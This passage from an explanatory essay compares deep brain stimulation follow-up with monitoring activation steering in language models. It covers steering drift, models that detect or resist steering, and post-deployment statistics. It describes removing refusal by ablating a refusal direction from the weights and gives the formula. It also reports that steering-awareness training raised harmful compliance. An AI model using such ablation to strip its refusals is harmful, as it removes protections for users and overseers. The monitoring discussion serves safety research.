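Without treatment, the total score rose by 4.7 points in three years, probably because the disease had progressed. Stimulation alone lowered that score by 18.0 points, or 41%. The stimulated score was only 13.3 points lower than the score before surgery, because this comparison subtracts the 4.7-point rise from the benefit. Patients also took 36% less medication than before surgery.

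By the same calculation, switching stimulation on still lowered the axial score by about a third, from 10.3 to 7.0. Some of that fall may come from neck rigidity, which is one of the six items in the score and tends to respond well. Comparing the stimulated score only with the 8.8 before surgery would suggest that stimulation had stopped helping, because that difference was not significant. Even with the best treatment, axial symptoms were worse than before surgery.

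Gait is the main long-term problem for some patients. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to a third of patients have persistent or new freezing of gait after STN surgery. Speech also worsened despite stimulation in the 15-year study that Wagle Shukla and colleagues cite.

Deep brain stimulation can stop controlling essential tremor altogether. Patients usually need more energy and more active contacts over the years. In some studies, patients were better at everyday activities after one year, but later lost that improvement except in eating. Researchers disagree about whether the brain adapts to the current or the disease advances. If adaptation is the cause, switching the stimulator off at night might slow it.

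Expert reprogramming can recover some lost benefit, as it did for the poor responders in the study that Monje and colleagues cite. It can also spare a patient an operation to move the lead.

### Finding the cause of a change

When a patient gets worse, the clinician has to consider the disease, the drugs, the device and the stimulation as possible causes. Raising the amplitude after every decline can make the patient worse, because too much current can bring back freezing of gait.

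Switching off the stimulation distinguishes some of these causes. A patient with essential tremor may become unsteady because current is reaching fibres from the cerebellum, or because unsteadiness is part of the disease. If the patient walks better with the stimulator off, the current is probably responsible. The test can take several days, and a temporary rebound of tremor can make the result harder to interpret.

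The clinician can check the device by measuring impedance, but ordinary variation makes the result harder to interpret. In one study of 94 patients, impedance in long-implanted electrodes varied by 18 to more than 600 ohms. A moderate change therefore doesn't prove a fault, although it can still matter in an older device that holds the voltage constant. To rule out medication, the clinician needs the dates of earlier dose changes as well as the current dose, since apathy can appear weeks after a change.

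### What registries add

Experts at Fleeting and colleagues' meeting estimate that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 DBS devices. Clinicians at a single centre see too few of these patients to notice rare problems. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000, a study of 35 patients has about a 3% chance of including at least one case, while a registry of 3,000 has about a 95% chance.

Registries also cover everyday practice at many hospitals, but they lose patients and data. Aldred and colleagues studied 46 patients with STN stimulation and had movement scores for 44 before stimulation, 37 at six months and 29 at one year. If the patients who dropped out did worse than the rest, the one-year average is too favourable. The registry also made later programming records optional, so most patients had none at one year.

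There seems to be no public registry of steering interventions. A registry would be most useful for recording failures, which researchers have less reason to publish. Each entry would have to include the model version, the settings and the follow-up results.

### Steering over a long conversation

Steering can build up during a conversation. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains that small changes can compound across layers and tokens, because each new token draws on stored results from earlier tokens. If those results already contain steering, new steering adds to it. The paper's alternative is to change the stored results once, before the answer begins.

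A calculation with invented numbers shows why a short test can miss this. If each turn adds a strength of 0.10 and carries over 50% of the previous turn's total, the effective strength is 0.10 in the first turn, 0.15 in the second and 0.175 in the third, and it approaches 0.20. With a carry-over of 60%, the effective strength would approach 0.25, which is above the ceiling of 0.22 in the invented layer-16 example.

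*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B over 20 turns with five concepts. The researchers chose every steering setting using only the first turn. The table shows the share of replies that both expressed the concept and remained fluent.

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |
| The paper's own method | 93% | 80% |
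| System prompt | 91% | 71% |

The ordinary vector failed because the model fell into repetitive loops. With the paper's own method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the overall decline came from lost fluency. A monitor that tracked only the concept would have shown an improvement.

Steering can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that learns its steering from single answers and then steers every token. Its concept score fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth. The model scored 0.65 higher when given the same requests on their own, so the drop came from the conversation rather than from harder requests. Prompting did worse, with an overall score of 0.25 at the tenth turn compared with 0.75 for steering. Training the method on long contexts kept the overall score above 1.3 throughout.

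Steering can remain about as effective when a single answer is longer. *VERS* (2026) describes a method that steers a reasoning model at paragraph breaks so that it doubts its own answers less often. The method removed 90% of doubting paragraphs on a problem set where unsteered answers averaged about 1,800 tokens, and 89% on one where they averaged about 5,600.

Long tests need an unsteered comparison at each turn of the conversation. Herbster and colleagues counted a sentence as reused if it closely resembled one from an earlier turn. Reuse increased even in unsteered conversations, so a team that measured only the steered model would have wrongly attributed the whole increase to steering.

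### Models that notice or resist steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. It corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of its answers, and the smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of theirs. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

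The model may be reacting mostly to its own text. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. But this didn't fully explain how the steered model stayed on topic after a correction. If visible mistakes trigger resistance, a model steered to agree less with false claims may have little to correct. The study didn't test that kind of steering.

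Changing the prompt can increase a model's resistance to steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, successful corrections rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. A developer might add such an instruction for ordinary reasons and unknowingly weaken the effect of a useful vector, so a new system prompt is a reason to retest the vector.

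Detecting steering and resisting it are separate abilities. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a concept to their activations. The models detected 0–8% of unfamiliar concepts before training, and the best detected 95.5% afterwards, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs.

The trained models were nevertheless easier to steer. In five of them, steering towards a wrong factual answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before training, partly because they stayed fluent at strengths that had made the original models incoherent. As a side effect, the training raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even with no steering vector added.

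The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the therapeutic window will close as models improve. In its tests on Gemma 3 models, larger versions had narrower windows, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The evidence is thin, since the main test used only five coding questions and a vector made from one pair of words, and commenters pointed out that better methods might work. But the window could plausibly narrow, so teams should remeasure it in every new version. None of these studies measured resistance in the strongest models of 2026.

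### Fine-tuning and new versions

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five models, then trained the models further. To remove refusal, they changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

Here d is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and dᵀW is the part of the matrix W that writes along d. In two of the models, they removed only a fraction of that part at each layer. In a separate experiment, they strengthened a brevity direction. The table shows averages for the five models.

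| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 108 |
| Steered | 6% | 61 |
| Steered, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 69 |
| Steered, then reinforcement learning | 7% | 59 |

Glass and colleagues measured how much of the effect survived:

share preserved = (original − after training) / (original − steered)

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering reduced the refusal rate from 96% to 1%. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose to 51%, so 45 points of the original 95-point reduction, or 47%, remained. Across the five models, refusal steering lost an average of 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is generally safer for steering.

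Only about 0.1% of the supervised examples contained refusals, but that may have been enough to bring refusal back. Training reversed at most 0.79% of the change that steering had made to the weights, so the models had apparently learned another way to refuse. A team that checked only whether the edit was still in the weights would have missed the return of refusal.

Herbster and colleagues had a better result with their honesty direction, which still corrected Llama after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They added the steering only after training, so training could not have adapted the model to it. That may explain the difference, but the two studies also tested different behaviours and models. Glass and colleagues did not test quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, but they cite evidence that it can restore knowledge a model was trained to forget.

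Directions can also keep working when moved to a related model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical performance and swapped them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same models. In most swaps, the receiving model got a meaningful part of the gain that its own vectors gave it.

*VERS* moved its direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to three larger ones. For each larger model, it ran the same text through that model and the original, fitted a linear map between the two sets of activations, and used the map to convert the direction. The accuracy columns show changes in percentage points.

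| Model size | Strength | Doubting paragraphs removed | Accuracy, easier problems | Accuracy, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.0 | 89% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 92% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 88% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.5 | 91% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The intended effect transferred well between models, but each model needed its own steering strength. Raising the strength from 1.5 to 2 made the largest model run to its length limit in 39% of answers. The larger models still solved nearly all the easier problems when steered, so the damage showed up only on hard ones. A test panel written for an old model may therefore be too easy to detect damage in its successor.

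None of these experiments moved a vector from one generation of models to the next, such as from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. If a team builds a new vector instead, it needn't worry just because the new one differs from the old. Braun found that vectors built from seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

### Changing users

A steered model's behaviour can change even if the model and the vector stay the same. *The Assistant Axis* describes models drifting from their usual character, which hardly happened in conversations about coding. If a coding assistant becomes popular with people who want emotional support, its average behaviour could therefore shift.

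The steering may also work less well for the new users. Braun cites evidence that steering vectors generalise poorly to prompts that differ from those used to create them. None of these studies followed a steered model in public use over months, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

### Detecting a rise in false agreement

Suppose the team in the invented example releases its steered model for chat. In the first month, the model agrees with 20% of users' false claims, up from 15% in the final test, because real users argue back. The team wants to know if the rate rises to 25%.

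It needs enough answers to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number required in each period is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With rates of 0.20 and 0.25, the team needs 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 replies to false claims in each of the two periods. If only 2% of conversations contain a false claim, it has to search about 54,500 conversations per period. It should take one reply per user, since several replies to the same person are not independent.

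A larger rise, from 20% to 30%, takes only about 290 answers per period to detect, so the team could run a small check every week and the full one every month.

Comparing each month only with the previous one would miss a slow rise. If agreement rises by one percentage point a month, it goes from 20% to 25% in five months, but detecting the first one-point rise would take about 25,600 answers in each month. The team should therefore also compare every month with the first.

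Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Twelve independent checks at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. At the 1% level, the chance falls to 11%, but each period then needs about 1,620 answers.

The team should first rescore some of the first month's answers with the current judge. If the rate of agreement is now higher, the judge has changed. Otherwise, the team can separate the remaining causes by running the model with steering on and off, using both the first month's prompts and current ones. Rigon and colleagues separated progression from benefit in much the same way. Each cell in this invented table gives the rate of false agreement with steering on, then off.

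| Finding | First month's prompts | Current prompts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 20%, 36% | – | – |
| Case A | 20%, 36% | 25%, 41% | Users have changed |
| Case B | 25%, 36% | 25%, 36% | Steering has weakened |
| Case C | 25%, 41% | 25%, 41% | The model or its system prompt has changed |

In cases A and C, steering still lowers agreement by 16 points, and a stronger vector would reduce agreement further without addressing the underlying cause. In case B, the team should first look for a fault, such as a software update that applies the vector at the wrong layer.

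### A record for each intervention

These comparisons are possible only if the team has written down what it released. The table shows a record for the invented model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact weights, numerical precision and system prompt |
| Site | Layer 16 of 32, all answer tokens; layer 12 in reserve |
| Direction | Difference of means, with the stored vector and the examples behind it |
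| Strength | 0.10 times the length of the residual stream |
| Thresholds in chat | Onset 0.08, ceiling 0.22 |
| Approved use | Chat only; the agent setting failed its test |
| Main result | False agreement fell from 30% to 15% on new prompts |
| Panel results | Every measure with steering on and off; none of 3,000 correct drug warnings rejected |
| Person responsible | A named engineer and a deputy, both able to switch steering off |
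| Triggers for retesting | New weights, precision, system prompt, software, judge or type of user; any alarm |
| Rollback | Set the strength to zero and restore the tested prompt, which lowers agreement to 21% |

Switching steering off returns the model to its original rate of false agreement, so the team has to test the rollback separately to confirm that the replacement prompt still works. The team should also start new conversations after a rollback, because old ones still contain steered answers.

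### When people disagree about a change

Besides mania, some patients develop compulsive gambling or hypersexuality under stimulation. A patient whose mood is merely elevated may feel better than they have in years and refuse a change in settings, while the clinician worries about their spending or their marriage. The patient has a strong claim to decide, but the stimulation may be affecting their judgement. It helps if patient and clinician agreed before treatment which changes should prompt a review and which relative the clinician may ask. The clinician can then propose trying a lower setting so that the patient can compare the two.

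If users of a steered model object to the change, the developer should tell them what the steering is for and take complaints about coldness seriously, but should not remove the steering just because users prefer a model that agrees with them. Participants in the forum discussion also disagreed about the model's interests. One was uneasy about steering a model without its consent, while another would do so if safety depended on it and make amends later if the model turned out to have been wronged.

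### A standard for monitoring

A team that relies on steering should monitor its effect on a fixed schedule, retest after every relevant change, and decide in advance which results would lead the team to turn steering off. This recommendation is an inference from clinical follow-up and short experiments on models, and nobody has tested it on a deployed system.

Checks should be frequent just after release and can become less frequent if results are stable, as DBS visits do. Each check should cover the intended effect, coherence and a sample of the side-effect panel, in conversations as long as those users have. Evaluators might score the first, fifth, tenth and twentieth turns with steering on and off.

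After fine-tuning the model or moving to a new version, the team should repeat the whole panel and remeasure both thresholds, even if the vector is still in place and nearly unchanged. If the new model answers almost all the old questions correctly, the team should add harder ones. Until those tests are complete, it should run the new version without steering and make no safety claims that depend on steering. If the unsteered model isn't safe enough to release, the team should keep the old version in service.
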